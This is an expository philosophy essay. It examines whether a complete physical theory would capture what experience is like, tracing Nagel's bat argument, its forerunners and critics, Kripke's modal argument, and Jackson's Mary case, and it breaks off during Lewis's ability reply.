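# Would a complete physical theory of the mind include what experience is like? Nagel's bat and the replies to it

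## The question, and what "complete" and "include" could mean

Philosophers of mind disagree about whether a complete physical theory of the mind would include what experience is like for the creature that has it. Such a theory would describe every cell in a brain, every signal between the cells and every law that governs those signals. But a toothache also feels a certain way to the person who has it. Philosophers call this the subjective character of the experience, or "what it is like" to have it. The best-known case for doubting that the theory would include it comes from the American philosopher Thomas Nagel, in *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (2024), an anniversary edition of an essay from 1974. Nagel argued that an objective physical theory seems bound to leave the subjective character out, and he used the bat to illustrate the difficulty.

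Most bats perceive the world mainly by sonar, or echolocation. A bat makes rapid, high-pitched shrieks and picks up the echoes from walls, branches and insects. Its brain compares each call with the echo and works out distance, for instance, from the delay between them. Sound takes about six thousandths of a second to reach a moth one metre away and return. According to Nagel, this lets bats tell distance, size, shape, motion and texture about as precisely as people can by sight.

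Nagel picked the bat because it is a mammal, and few people doubt that mammals have experience. He thought readers would begin to doubt that wasps or flounders have any. But the bat's main sense, echolocation, is unlike any sense humans rely on, so nobody can work out what an echo is like for a bat by remembering something similar. It may be a little like hearing, or like seeing, or like neither. Nagel was also familiar with bats. They nested in the woodwork of his country house in Pennsylvania, and at Rockefeller University in 1973–1974 he had long conversations with Donald Griffin, the zoologist who discovered their echolocation.

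### What the physicalists claimed to have explained

Physicalism, or materialism, is the view that everything, including the mind, is physical, or at least that the physical facts determine everything else. A flash of lightning, for example, is an electrical discharge, so once the charge has jumped from cloud to ground, nothing more has to happen for there to be lightning. Physicalists think that, in the same way, once the right events occur in the nerves and brain, nothing more has to happen for there to be a toothache.

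Reduction is more ambitious than physicalism. To reduce one kind of thing to another is to explain the first by showing that it is nothing over and above the second. Chemists reduced water to H2O by showing how H2O molecules produce water's familiar behaviour, including its boiling point. Someone can be a physicalist without having such an explanation. Nagel cites Donald Davidson, who held that mental events have physical descriptions but that no general theory could link the mental to the physical.

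Functionalists define a mental state by its causes, its effects and its relations to other states. For them, thirst is the state that dehydration causes and that makes an animal drink, or makes a person go to the fridge if they also believe there is beer in it. Since the definition doesn't involve neurons, a Martian with very different insides would be thirsty too if it had a state with the same causes, effects and relations.

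These ideas became influential as behaviourism declined. From the 1920s to the 1950s, behaviourist psychologists studied only the observable behaviour of people and animals, and many would not discuss consciousness at all. Crane's *A Short History of Philosophical Theories of Consciousness in the 20th Century* quotes the psychologist E. C. Tolman, who in 1932 used the name "raw feels" for the part of sensation that this approach left out. Tolman thought that science could never discover whether one person's raw feel of red matches another's, and he left it to philosophers to decide whether raw feels exist.

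J. J. C. Smart, a philosopher in Adelaide, wanted a physical account of the mind that left nothing out. His *Sensations and Brain Processes* (1959), which built on a paper by U. T. Place, argued that a sensation is a brain process in the same strict sense that lightning is an electrical discharge. Smart offered this as a claim about the world and denied that it followed from the meanings of words. A peasant who has never heard of neurons can report an ache, just as he can report lightning while knowing nothing about electricity. Smart thought that if sensations merely accompanied brain processes, nature would need extra laws tying each sensation to some arrangement of billions of neurons. He found such laws unbelievable, and admitted that this was "largely a confession of faith". Lycan, in *Giving Dualism its Due*, shares the disbelief but points out that it is not an argument. Smart also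 argued from simplicity that if his theory and dualism (the view that experiences are something extra) fit the facts equally well, we should prefer the theory with fewer unexplained laws. That is a reason to prefer physicalism only if physicalism can account for sensations.

The objection Smart found hardest was that even if having an orange after-image is a brain process, the experience still has a felt quality, its orangeness, that no description of neurons mentions. Smart replied that a person who reports the after-image is saying only that something is going on which is like what goes on when he really sees an orange in good light. The report doesn't specify what that something is, so it may well be a brain process. This reply works if people can notice that two experiences are alike without being able to say in what respect, and Smart was not sure that they can. He also could not say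 what distinguishes the brain processes that are experiences from those that are not. So even if he was right that sensations are brain processes, he had not explained why some brain activity feels like anything.

*An Argument for the Identity Theory* (1966, reprinted in Lewis 1983) argues that experiences are physical states. David Lewis held that an experience is the experience it is because of its causal role, meaning its typical causes and effects. Materialists believe that certain physical states in fact fill those roles. If they are right, the experiences are those physical states. In a later paper, Lewis treated mental states in general the same way, as the occupants of roles that connect them to the senses and to behaviour. D. M. Armstrong worked out a causal analysis of the whole mind in 1968. Hilary Putnam had meanwhile argued that pain is the functional state itself, whatever tissue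 realises it, so an octopus and a human being can share it.

If any of these accounts is right, a theory that describes what pain does, and what in the body does it, leaves nothing about pain to explain. Critics soon doubted the premise about causal roles. Crane reports that Ned Block and Jerry Fodor argued in 1972 that the same functional description could be true of two creatures with quite different experiences, or of a creature with none. Nagel's essay makes a similar objection.

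### Farrell's bat and Sprigge's definition

B. A. Farrell asked about the bat before Nagel did, in a 1950 paper called "Experience", and thought the question posed no problem for materialism. Gökel (2020) gives the fullest account of his reasoning, in *Nagel’ın Düşüncesinin Öncüleri* ("Precursors of Nagel's Thought"). Farrell starts with a man in a laboratory who looks at a red patch and says so. An onlooker complains that the psychologists have recorded the man's responses but missed his experience. Farrell answers that they have missed nothing, because anything the man can pick out will turn out to be a feature of the patch or of his own reaction to it, which leaves no features for the experience itself.

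Farrell then tests this on a Martian with a sort of radio sense. Somebody who knew everything about the Martian's reactions would still wonder what it was like to be one. Farrell thinks this sounds sensible because it resembles wondering what it is like to be an opium smoker, or to hear as a bat does. But a curious person can take up opium. He will then know the drug at first hand and be able to tell real smokers from pretenders, though in Farrell's view he will have added nothing to science. First-hand knowledge is conceivable even in the bat's case, since a witch might turn the inquirer into a bat. Knowing something "at first hand" ordinarily contrasts with learning it from somebody else. In the Martian's case, learning from somebody else is supposed to be impossible in principle, so Farrell concludes that the phrase has lost its sense. The only gap he recognises is between the firing of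 the cortex and the response of the whole organism, and he expects science to close it.

This argument persuades only if every genuine way of knowing a thing must have a second-hand counterpart, which is close to what is in dispute. Materialists still found Farrell useful. Smart, for example, cites him when explaining why nobody seems able to attribute any properties to raw feels.

Timothy Sprigge, who was sympathetic to idealism, reached the same wording from the opposing position. His 1971 paper "Final Causes" is about whether explanations by purpose are a distinct kind, and he concluded that they ultimately involve a conscious agent. To wonder what it is like to be something, he wrote, is to wonder about its consciousness, and nobody can wonder this about a thing he takes to be unconscious. So a conscious creature is one that there is something it is like to be. Sprigge held that this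 question is different from any about behaviour or mechanism. In Gökel's account of the paper, a psychologist may know very well what psychopaths are like and have no idea what it is like to be one. Physical science makes no reference to such qualities, and Sprigge took consciousness to be non-physical by nature. In Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, a reviewer of his collected essays, *The Importance of Subjectivity*, credits him with anticipating Nagel by a few years.

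Nagel acknowledged Farrell and Sprigge in a footnote of 1986 and again in the 2024 preface, where he explains that when he wrote the essay he had forgotten Farrell and had not read Sprigge. The phrase was in use before any of the three wrote. Jonathan Farrell (2016), in *‘What it is Like’ Talk is not Technical Talk*, found Bertrand Russell writing in 1926 that "We know what it is like to see a star", and argues that philosophers who talk this way are using ordinary English. The wording is slightly misleading because, as Nagel notes, "what it is like" here means how something is for the subject, not what it resembles.

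### Fixing, deriving and conveying

Farrell and Sprigge asked nearly the same question and reached opposite answers. They disagreed about consciousness, but people can also easily talk past one another on this question, because a theory can include an experience in one sense and leave it out in another. Suppose zoologists finish a complete physical account of a bat's auditory system and whatever else in its brain matters to how an echo seems to the bat, and a human reader understands all of it. Does the account include what the echo is like?

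A complete physical theory may include experience in the sense that the facts in it *fix* the experience. Any bat in exactly the physical state described would then have exactly that experience, and could not have had another or none. The words "could not" matter because a dualist may agree that in nature the same brain state always goes with the same experience, on the grounds that special laws, which Smart refused to believe in, join the two. A physicalist claims that the physical facts suffice without those laws. Crane gives a formula that Frank Jackson took over from Lewis: a world that copies all the physical facts of this one, and has nothing added, copies everything.

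A further question is whether anyone could *derive* the experience from the account, that is, deduce what the echo is like. Nagel has an example that shows how an account might fix the experience without anyone being able to derive it, although he uses it for a slightly different purpose. Someone who knows nothing about insects locks a caterpillar in a sterile safe and weeks later finds a butterfly there. He has good reason to think that the butterfly is or was the caterpillar, but no idea how that could be so. Similarly, the reader of the bat book might have excellent evidence that the echo experience is a certain process in the bat's brain and still be unable to deduce what the echo is like from the description of that process.

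Some philosophers think this is our actual situation. Maxwell (1968), in *Understanding Sensations*, agreed with Smart that sensations are brain processes, but held that there are facts about them that no physical theory can describe, because physicists frame their descriptions to avoid mentioning such facts. Joseph Levine, who coined the phrase "explanatory gap" in 1983, thinks materialism is probably true but that nobody can deduce the facts about consciousness from it.

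Functionalists like Lewis have reason to be more hopeful. If an experience is by definition whatever fills a certain causal role, the reader can deduce the role from the physics and the experience from the role. John Foster attacks this route in *A Defense of Dualism* by asking whether a person blind from birth could fully know what seeing is like from information about the bodies and brains of the sighted. He thinks a theory that implies this is possible fails to do justice to conscious experience. *Thinking About Feeling* instead describes a Martian who has no sensations like ours but works out what they are like. He grasps that sensation consists in monitoring one's own commands for action, and infers what he would believe, what attitudes he would have and what he would be unable to say if he monitored his own commands that way. If there is no more to an experience than this, he has succeeded.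 Foster's blind person could presumably make similar inferences about the sighted, and the two sides disagree about whether anything would still be missing.

Suppose that the derivation succeeds, and the reader of the bat book can state truly and in detail how one echo differs for the bat from another. The book might still fail to *convey* the experience. Reading it would not enable her to perceive by sonar, and she might not even be able to imagine doing so. A novelist can convey the sourness of a lime because most readers have tasted something sour, but this reader has no comparable experience to draw on. Nagel would object to the supposition itself, since he thinks that no one can form a conception of the bat's experience without being able to take up the bat's point of view, at least roughly. Farrell would say that she already knows all there is to know about the bat's experience.

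Whether a book conveys an experience depends partly on who reads it. An intelligent bat reading about sonar might call the experience to mind at once, while a human reading the same book still could not imagine it. The human's failure to imagine sonar does not by itself show whether she could have deduced what it is like, much less whether the physical facts determine what it is like.

"Complete" is ambiguous too. A complete physical theory could be today's physics with its concepts kept and its gaps filled, or it could be the final science, whatever that turns out to contain. Smart expected new ultimate laws, but thought they would concern simple constituents, "whatever ultimate particles are then in vogue". Nagel does not tie "physical" to contemporary physics either, and requires only that anything physical be objective. A bat book written in today's terms could therefore leave out something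 that a book written in the terms of the final science would contain, so a person can consistently answer no about the first and yes about the second.

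## Nagel's 1974 argument, step by step

Nagel wrote his essay against philosophers who expected a familiar kind of explanation to work for the mind as well. Genes had turned out to be DNA and lightning an electrical discharge, so experiences would presumably turn out to be brain processes or functional states. He thought these comparisons ignored consciousness, which is what makes the relation between mind and body so hard to understand in the first place. The essay has no numbered premises, but its argument runs roughly as follows:

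1. A creature has conscious experience if and only if there is something it is like to be that creature, and what an experience is like for its subject is essential to the experience.
2. Only from a certain type of point of view can anyone form a conception of what a given experience is like.
3. A physical theory is objective, so creatures with very different points of view can all understand it.
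4. When scientists reduce something to the physical, they set aside how it appears from a particular point of view. This works because the appearance is not part of the thing they are explaining.
5. What an experience is like is part of what a theory of the mind has to explain, so setting aside the subject's point of view takes us further from the experience.
6. The familiar reductions therefore give us no idea how a physical theory could account for experience, and nobody has another model to offer.
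7. So we have, at present, no conception of how physicalism could be true.

Other reconstructions give the bat a larger role. Kind (2011), in *Nagel's "What Is It Like to Be a Bat" Argument against Physicalism*, starts from the claim that humans can neither experience nor imagine anything like a bat's sonar. Kind infers from this that only the bat's point of view gives an understanding of what sonar is like, and then that physicalism cannot capture all the essential facts about experience. Kind notes that Nagel himself claims only that we currently lack the concepts to see how physicalism could be true. The inference from human failure is also weak, because a dolphin capable of philosophy might succeed where we fail. The argument is stronger if the bat only illustrates premise 2.

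### Experience and point of view

Nagel bases his objection to functionalism on premise 1. We could ascribe any system of functional states to a robot that behaved exactly like a person but experienced nothing. Nagel allows that there may be no such robots, because perhaps anything complex enough to behave like a person would have experiences. But nobody could discover that just by analysing the concept of experience, so a functional definition does not tell us what experience is. He accepts that pains cause behaviour and can be described by what they do, but denies that this is all there is to say about them. He also warns that a reduction that looks plausible when it leaves out consciousness may not extend to it.

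Nagel illustrates premise 2 by asking what happens when we try to imagine being a bat. A reader can picture having webbed arms, flying around at dusk to catch insects in her mouth, seeing very poorly, finding her way by high-pitched echoes and spending the day upside down in an attic. But this tells her only what it would be like for her to behave as a bat does, not what it is like for the bat. Imagining additions to her present experience, or subtractions from it, doesn't help, because she is still drawing on that experience. Even if she could gradually turn into a bat, nothing in her present constitution would let her imagine now how things would seem to her after the change.

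She can still work out the general type of each experience the bat has. From its anatomy and behaviour she can tell that sonar is a kind of three-dimensional forward perception, and that bats probably feel some versions of pain, fear, hunger and lust. Similarly, somebody who has never tasted cumin can know that a curry tastes of some spice.

Nagel argues that a bat's experience has a precise character even if no human can conceive of it. He asks us to imagine intelligent Martians, built quite differently from us, who study human beings and find that they cannot conceive of our experience in any detail. They might conclude that only a few general words such as "perception" and "appetite" apply to us, and that there is nothing precise it is like to be human. We know they would be wrong, because we know what it is like to be us. A sceptic who said that there is nothing more to know about a bat's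 experience, and that talk of its precise character is empty, would be making the same mistake. Nagel adds that there is nothing odd about facts that humans lack the concepts to understand. The infinite numbers that Georg Cantor discovered in the nineteenth century would have existed even if the Black Death had killed everybody before then.

Nagel uses "point of view" to mean a type, which many individuals can share. One person can often say correctly what another person's experience is like, and in that sense facts about experience are perfectly objective. But to understand such a report, a listener has to be similar enough to the subject to take up the subject's point of view, and this gets harder as the two become less alike. Nagel says, for example, that he has no access to the experience of a person deaf and blind from birth. The philosopher Frank Jackson took Nagel to be asking for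 knowledge of one individual "from the inside". *More on the knowledge argument* (2011), a set of lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, calls that a bit unfair because Nagel means a type of point of view.

A human zoologist can, however, learn the physical facts about a bat's brain without being able to imagine what perceiving by sonar is like. Nagel thinks Martians might likewise learn more about the human brain than we ever will.

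### What happens to the point of view in a reduction

Nagel says explicitly that it is too quick to conclude that physics cannot explain experience just because experience depends on a point of view and physics does not. A Martian scientist with no sense of sight, for example, could never fully understand the human concept of lightning, because people acquire that concept partly by seeing flashes. But he could measure the charge in the cloud and the current in the bolt, and arrive at the same physics of lightning as ours. He and we would be thinking about the same thing, even though we came to it by different senses. The look of the flash helps humans identify lightning, but it is not part of lightning.

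Physicists discovered that sound is a wave in air or some other medium. A Martian without hearing could understand everything they say about frequency and pressure. Their account leaves out how a trumpet sounds to a listener, which they can treat as an effect of the wave on creatures with ears. So they have reduced the sound but not the experience of hearing it. Nagel sees nothing wrong with this when the aim is to understand the world outside the mind. In fact, he thinks such reductions succeed only because scientists first remove the viewpoint of any particular species from what they are trying to reduce.

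But when we want to explain the hearing itself, we can't set it aside as an effect on somebody's mind, because it is already in the mind. This is the reasoning behind premise 5. With lightning, each step away from the human viewpoint brings us closer to what lightning really is. Nagel does not assume that these steps end in a completely objective description of the thing in itself, and he prefers to speak of objectivity as a direction in which understanding can travel. With experience, that direction seems to be the wrong one. If we describe a toothache in terms that a creature unable to imagine toothache could understand, we have described something about the tooth, the nerves or the sufferer's behaviour, and we seem to have moved away from how it feels.

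The argument applies to toothaches as well as to bat sonar. But we feel toothaches ourselves, so we already have the right point of view. When we read a description of pain nerves, it is easy to supply the feeling from memory and think the description contained it, which nobody can do with a description of bat sonar.

### Matter, energy and the word "is"

Nagel argues that the word "are" in "mental events are physical events" explains very little by itself, though a physicalist may find the statement perfectly clear. When somebody says that one thing is another, we usually have a rough idea how the two terms could refer to the same thing. For example, we identify lightning by the flash we see and electrical discharge through instruments and theory, and we understand how both terms can refer to the same thing because the discharge causes the flash.

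Without that background, we may understand every word of an identity claim and still not understand the claim. Nagel imagines a Greek philosopher before Socrates saying that matter is energy. The philosopher would have been right, and would have known what "is" means, but would have had no theory that let him conceive how the claim could be true. Nagel adds that most people today are not much better off, since they learn the sentence at school and accept it without any conception of what makes it true.

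Nagel thinks "pain is a brain process" is in this position now, and that the comparison with lightning does not help. If "pain" works as "lightning" does, it refers to a brain process through some effect that process has on us, presumably a painful feeling. But that feeling would be distinct from the brain process, and it is what we wanted to explain. We could avoid this by saying that "pain" refers to the brain process through the behaviour it causes, such as wincing, but Nagel thinks this gives a false account of what we mean by "pain".

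Nagel uses the example of a caterpillar to show that we can still have evidence that physicalism is true. A man who knows nothing about metamorphosis locks a caterpillar in a safe and later finds a butterfly there. He has good reason to connect the two, although for all he knows a tiny winged parasite inside the caterpillar ate it and grew. Nagel thinks we likewise have some reason to believe that sensations are physical processes, without understanding how they could be. If anything, the analogy understates our difficulty. The man could fit a window in the safe and watch the change next time, but according to premise 5, watching the brain more closely would not give us the kind of understanding we lack.

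### What Nagel did not claim

Nagel wrote in the essay that it would be "a mistake to conclude that physicalism must be false". He reasoned that the failure of theories that start from a bad analysis of the mind proves nothing about theories that don't. Nine years earlier, in a passage quoted in Tümkaya's *A Novel Reading of Thomas Nagel's "Challenge" to Physicalism* (2021), he had said that physicalism "repels me although I am persuaded of its truth". Many philosophers have nevertheless read the essay as a refutation of physicalism, and Tümkaya collects a long list of them.

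Tümkaya goes further and argues that Nagel has remained an unusual kind of physicalist who wants to revise our everyday ideas about the mind until we can understand how physicalism can be true. This reading fits Nagel's early papers better than his later ones. In his 2024 preface, he counts himself among those who think that, because consciousness is real, physical science cannot be a full account of nature. It seems fair to call him a critic of physicalism today, but his 1974 essay does not argue that physicalism is false.

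On another common reading, the argument depends on our inability to know what it is like to be a bat. Nagasawa (2003) reconstructs it this way in *Thomas vs. Thomas*. If physicalism is true, somebody who knows everything physical about bats knows everything about bats, including what it is like to be one. No human being can know that, however much physical knowledge they have, so physicalism is false. Nagasawa then tries to block the argument with a principle from Thomas Aquinas, who held that God's inability to do something impossible, such as drawing a square circle, does not count against his omnipotence. Nagasawa argues that it is likewise impossible to know, while remaining human, what it is like for a bat to be a bat, so our failure to know it does not show that our knowledge of bats is incomplete.

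Gorman's *Nagasawa vs. Nagel* answers this well. Suppose I boast that I can play any piano piece with one hand tied behind my back, and you name a Beethoven sonata with notes too far apart for one hand. I can hardly defend myself by pointing out that nobody could play it that way, because that is exactly why my boast was false. Similarly, if physicalism implies that a human being could know everything about bats, and no human being could, that counts against physicalism. A physicalist should question whether her view has this implication. She holds that the physical facts determine what the echo is like, but it doesn't follow, without a further premise, that somebody who knew those facts would know what it is like.

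Nagel rejects this reading in the eighth note to his essay, where he says he is not asking whether we can know what it is like to be a bat. He even suggests that we might get some idea of it by starting from the experience of blind people who find objects by clicking. His point is that to form any conception of the bat's experience, we must take up the bat's point of view, and if we can do this only roughly, our conception will be rough too. So a person who was very good at imagining sonar would not be a counterexample, because she would have succeeded by taking up the bat's point of view, which understanding a physical theory does not require.

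Nagel repeats in 2024 that the point about the bat was "just a subsidiary step" towards a conclusion about reduction. He also denies that he placed consciousness beyond scientific understanding. He thinks the 1974 essay shows that science should not limit itself to theories like those of the physical sciences, which study an external world through observations that different people can share. The essay already suggests an "objective phenomenology" that would describe experiences in terms intelligible to creatures that cannot have them.

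### Why a necessary link would look accidental

If physicalism is true, some physical processes feel a certain way to the creature that undergoes them, and Nagel says in note 11 that they necessarily do. He says his view is closely related to that of Saul Kripke, whose lectures on names and possibility appeared two years before the essay.

In *Naming and Necessity* (1980), Kripke calls an expression a rigid designator if it picks out the same thing in every possible situation. "Benjamin Franklin" is a rigid designator, but "the inventor of bifocals" is not, because Franklin could have lived without inventing anything, and then the phrase would have picked out somebody else or nobody. If two rigid designators name the same thing, they could not have named different things. Kripke argues that "heat" and "molecular motion" are both rigid, and so are "pain" and "C-fibre stimulation", the stock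 example of a brain process in these debates. So if pain is C-fibre stimulation, neither could occur without the other.

Yet it certainly seems just as conceivable that someone's C-fibres could fire while he feels nothing as that Franklin could never have made a pair of spectacles. Kripke knows that such impressions can mislead. Heat without molecular motion may also seem possible, and he explains this by the fact that we identify heat by a sensation it gives us. Something other than molecular motion could have given us that sensation, and we confuse this real possibility with the impossible one of heat without molecular motion.

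No such explanation works for pain, because any state that felt like pain would be pain. Kripke illustrates this by describing what God would have to do to create the world. To make heat, God only has to set molecules moving. Making it feel hot to somebody takes the further work of creating animals with the right sensations. If God creates C-fibres and stimulates them, there still seems to be work left, since God must make the creatures feel the stimulation as pain, and not as a tickle or as nothing. If that work is real, pain is distinct from the stimulation. Kripke concluded that the usual forms of materialism face serious difficulties, although he admitted that he had not ruled out every materialist reply.

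Nagel proposes an explanation of why a mental state and a brain process could seem separable even if they were necessarily connected. He thinks that we imagine things in different ways. To imagine something perceptually, we put ourselves in a state like the one we would be in if we perceived it, as when we visualise a brain on an operating table. To imagine something sympathetically, we put ourselves in a state like the thing itself, as when we call up a faint feeling of toothache. We can imagine only mental states in this second way. (He also mentions symbolic imagination, but leaves it aside.) Suppose I try to imagine a toothache without the brain process that goes with it. I call up the ache sympathetically and visualise a brain in which the relevant cells are inactive. Because these two acts of imagination are independent, neither can interfere with the other, so I will always seem to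 succeed, even if the ache and the brain process are necessarily connected.

Philosophers disagree about whether this works. Christopher Hill and Brian McLaughlin have developed the idea in detail. Doggett and Stoljar, in *Does Nagel's Footnote Eleven Solve the Mind-Body Problem?*, examine several versions of it and reject them all. On one version, we cannot combine the two kinds of imagination and only think we do. On another, we can combine them, but the result is not a reliable guide to what is possible. They object that either version would rule out too much, including the standard case against behaviourism, in which we imagine a perfect actor who behaves exactly as if he were in pain but feels none. Most philosophers trust this case, though it also combines an outward picture with a claim about feeling. Doggett and Stoljar also ask why independence should make imagination unreliable.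 Imagining a lemon by sight and imagining it by touch seem independent too, but nobody thinks we go wrong when we imagine a lemon that we both see and feel.

Doggett and Stoljar's remaining objection concerns zombies, imaginary creatures physically just like us but without any experience. They say we can imagine a zombie by leaving experience out, without imagining any experience sympathetically, just as we can imagine being blind without picturing darkness. So Nagel's explanation does not apply to the case that troubles physicalists most.

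This last objection seems weaker than the others. When I visualise a person or a brain, the picture is the same whether or not I suppose that there is experience in it. I make the creature a zombie by adding the words "and it feels nothing", and nothing in the picture could conflict with them. Nagel said something close to this. The difference between the lemon and the toothache also supports him. If I imagine a lemon that looks round and feels like a cube, I notice the conflict. No combination of an ache with a picture of neurons ever produces a conflict, so I can learn little from the absence of one.

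The perfect actor is a harder case, because Nagel himself appeals to robots that behave like people and experience nothing. But he needs them only to show that the concept of experience is not a functional concept, and he leaves open whether such robots are possible. Note 11 also makes a limited claim. If its argument works, it removes a reason to think that pain or the brain process could occur without the other, but it gives no reason to think that this is impossible. Nagel says he finds a necessary link between them incomprehensible without further explanation. He still held this view in *Conceiving the Impossible and the Mind-Body Problem* (1998), where he wrote that the appearance of an accidental connection "must be an illusion", but that the usual reductions are not the way to dispel it.

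### From how we understand experience to what it is

Premise 2 is about how creatures understand experience, but the conclusion is about whether experience could be physical, so the conclusion may not follow. A harbour that sailors know only from the sea may also have a road leading to it. Similarly, experience may be physical even if creatures understand it only from their own point of view.

Sundström (2002), in *Nagel's Case Against Physicalism*, uses Nagel's own example to show that premise 2 cannot support the conclusion alone. The sightless Martian cannot understand how lightning looks to us, yet lightning is still reducible. So even if only bats understand what an echo is like for a bat, the experience could still have an objective nature that anybody could study. To rule this out, Nagel needs the claim that what an experience is like is essential to it, whereas the look of lightning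 is not essential to lightning. Sundström finds this claim in the opening pages of Nagel's essay. Commentators tend to overlook it, perhaps because Nagel gives it only a few sentences and spends almost a third of the essay on bats and Martians.

Sundström also finds a different argument in the middle of the essay, one that doesn't depend on differences between species. Nagel asks how a Martian, or even a human physiologist, could be observing my experiences when he looks into my brain. Nagel adds in a note that a physiologist who found a tiny image of the *Mona Lisa* there would still have no reason to identify it with my experience of the painting. Sundström thinks a physicalist can deny that my experiences are unobservable. If they are brain states, the physiologist sees them without recognising them, as a person might look at liquid iron without knowing that it is iron. And an experience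 of a painting need not resemble the painting, just as a text about a pink pig need not be pink. This reply doesn't show that experiences are brain states, only that Nagel's question gives no independent reason to think they aren't.

Sundström suggests a physicalist reply to premise 2, which is that what an experience is like depends entirely on what it is an experience of. Seeing green differs from seeing yellow because green differs from yellow. If so, once we knew everything that a bat's experiences represent, we would have all the material anyone could have for understanding what it is like to be the bat. We might still be unable to imagine it, but that would be a practical limitation, like our inability to run like leopards, which doesn't stop us from describing their running completely.

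We too perceive the shapes, textures and other features that bats detect by sonar, and Sundström knows of no evidence that bats experience any features that we don't. So if this reply is right, the echo experience would have to consist of things we already experience, without the colours and whatever else we normally experience along with them. Some physicalists will accept this surprising consequence, but others may take it as a sign that there is more to an experience than what it represents.

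Even if the reply works, it does not explain why there is anything it is like to have an experience. Sundström considers this the point on which physicalists have least to offer. People with blindsight, a result of brain damage, deny seeing anything in part of their visual field but can guess remarkably well what is there. They represent those objects, apparently without there being anything it is like to do so. Requiring the information to be easy to use does not seem to solve the problem. A person absorbed in her work may faintly hear the refrigerator, though it takes a small effort to use the sound. It takes no more effort to call up the belief that there is a cup somewhere in the building, yet there was nothing it was like to hold that belief before she thought of it.

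The best reply to the worry about the harbour draws on Kripke's point about pain. A harbour is distinct from the view of it from the sea, so we can give up the view and keep the harbour. Similarly, something can look like lightning without being lightning. But anything that felt exactly like pain would be pain, and every pain feels like something. How a pain feels is therefore not a view of the pain that we could replace with a better one. So when Nagel talks about how an experience is for its subject, he is already talking about what the experience is.

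I think this reply saves premise 5 but leaves a gap later in the argument. A critic can agree that the feeling is essential to the pain and still suggest that a physiologist could also describe the feeling in different terms. The fact that we now have only one way to conceive of it does not show that there is no other. Nagel seems to accept this, since he ends note 8 with "Or so it seems in our present state of understanding". He would also hardly have proposed an objective phenomenology if he thought he had proved that experience has no objective side.

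Nagel can say that the critic has not explained how the two descriptions could be of one thing. We can explain this for lightning, because the electrical discharge causes the flash by which we recognise it. Nobody has a similar explanation for pain that doesn't bring in a second feeling. This supports Nagel's conclusion that we do not yet understand how physicalism could be true. It also gives us reason to doubt that anyone using our present concepts could derive what an echo is like for a bat from the physical facts about the bat. Whether those facts fix what the echo is like is a separate question. A physicalist with other evidence can go on believing that they do, just as someone who locks a caterpillar in a safe and later finds a butterfly there can believe that one became the other without knowing how.

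## Whether not knowing what it is like means a fact is missing

Nagel allowed that physicalism might be true, although nobody understood how it could be. Frank Jackson, in *Epiphenomenal Qualia* (1982), argued that it is false, because someone could know every physical fact about a person and still not know a certain fact about that person's experience. If he was right, a human who has read a complete physical account of bats and still doesn't know what an echo is like for them is missing a fact that the account leaves out.

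### Fred, Mary and the missing fact

Jackson began with an imaginary man, Fred, who has better colour vision than anyone else on record. Fred sorts a heap of ripe tomatoes into two piles. If someone shuffles the tomatoes while he is blindfolded, he sorts them into the same two piles once the blindfold is off. He says the piles differ in colour as much as yellow and blue do, and physiologists confirm that his eyes distinguish two groups of wavelengths that ours do not. Even if they learned everything physical about Fred, they would still want to know what the extra colour is like. They would expect to find out if surgeons gave them a visual system like his.

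Fred is halfway to the bat, since he has an experience that nobody else has had. The more famous case needs only ordinary people and ordinary colours. Mary is a brilliant scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room, learning about the world from black-and-white books and television. She learns all of completed physics, chemistry and neurophysiology, including what every brain state does. Then somebody lets her out and she sees a ripe tomato. Jackson (1986), in *What Mary Didn't Know*, sets out the argument in roughly these steps:

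1. Before she leaves the room, Mary knows every physical fact about other people.
2. When she sees the tomato, she learns something about other people, namely what it is like for them to see red.
3. So while she was in the room, there was a fact about other people that she did not know.
4. So some facts about other people are not physical, and physicalism is false.

The argument has to be about what Mary learns about other people. Everyone agrees that she has a new experience, and a physicalist expects new facts about her because her brain has changed. But other people were seeing red all the time she was studying them, so what she learns about their experience was already true. Nor did she just fail to draw a conclusion from what she knew. As Jackson says, when she sees the tomato, she won't say that she could have worked this out earlier with a little more logic.

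Jackson admits that he can't prove step 2, but most people find it obvious. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Qualia* cites a 2022 survey in which 82% of respondents said that Mary in her room would not know what it is like to see red. Knut Nordby, a specialist in colour vision who saw no colours, came close to being a real-life Mary. Some philosophers, most famously Daniel Dennett, reply that we underestimate how much someone who knew everything physical could work out.

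Jackson insisted that his argument about Mary was not Nagel's. He took Nagel to be asking how we could get from experiences we have had to one we haven't, as someone who knows many shades of blue might imagine a missing one. We can't do this with bats because they are too unlike us. But physicalism makes no claim about how well human beings can imagine, so Jackson saw no objection to it there. If physicalism were true, Mary would already have the information and would not need to imagine anything. She is also human, like the people she studies, so an alien point of view can't explain her ignorance. And when she leaves the room, we can point to the moment she learns what she had been missing, whereas a human zoologist never gets to have a bat's experience.

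The two arguments are closer than this suggests. In a footnote, Jackson observes that by the end of the essay Nagel is complaining about all existing theories of mind, even those that accept non-physical "qualia", the felt qualities of experience. The philosopher Paul Churchland raised a similar objection to Jackson's argument. Suppose Mary also watches black-and-white lectures in which a dualist explains everything about ectoplasm and qualia. She would still learn something from seeing the tomato, so the argument seems to refute dualism as well. Jackson replied that such lectures could not teach her everything about qualia, whereas nobody needs a colour television to learn physics. This answer is fair, but it makes his argument depend on the feature of physics that Nagel stressed, that people can learn it whatever experiences they have had.

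### The ability reply

Laurence Nemirow and David Lewis agree that Mary gains something when she leaves the room, but deny that it is a fact. Lewis (1983), in *Postscript to "Mad Pain and Martian Pain"*, gives the example of Vegemite, a yeast spread popular in Australia. If you have never tasted it, you don't know what tasting it is like, and lectures on physiology won't teach you. Once you have tasted it, you can recognise the taste, imagine it, and use your imagination to predict whether you would accept a second helping of Vegemite ice cream. Lewis thinks these abilities are all you have gained. For Lewis, gaining information means ruling out possibilities that were open before, and tasting Vegemite rules out none. Lewis (1988), in *What Experience Teaches*, adds the ability to remember the experience.

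Lewis compares us to a machine with two parts. One part is a data bank, which stores what users tell the machine and reasons about it. The other makes a template of any pattern that someone shows the machine, and uses the template to recognise the pattern later. The machine may not be able to make a template from a description alone, so it could have a full description of a pattern and no template for it. When someone then shows it the pattern, it gains an ability but no new information.

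A human who reads the bat book is in the same position as the machine before anyone shows it the pattern. She cannot imagine the experience of an echo from a moth, and would not recognise it if she had it. On Lewis's view, she still knows every fact about the bat, just as someone who has studied every muscle a cyclist uses but cannot ride may know every fact about cyclists.

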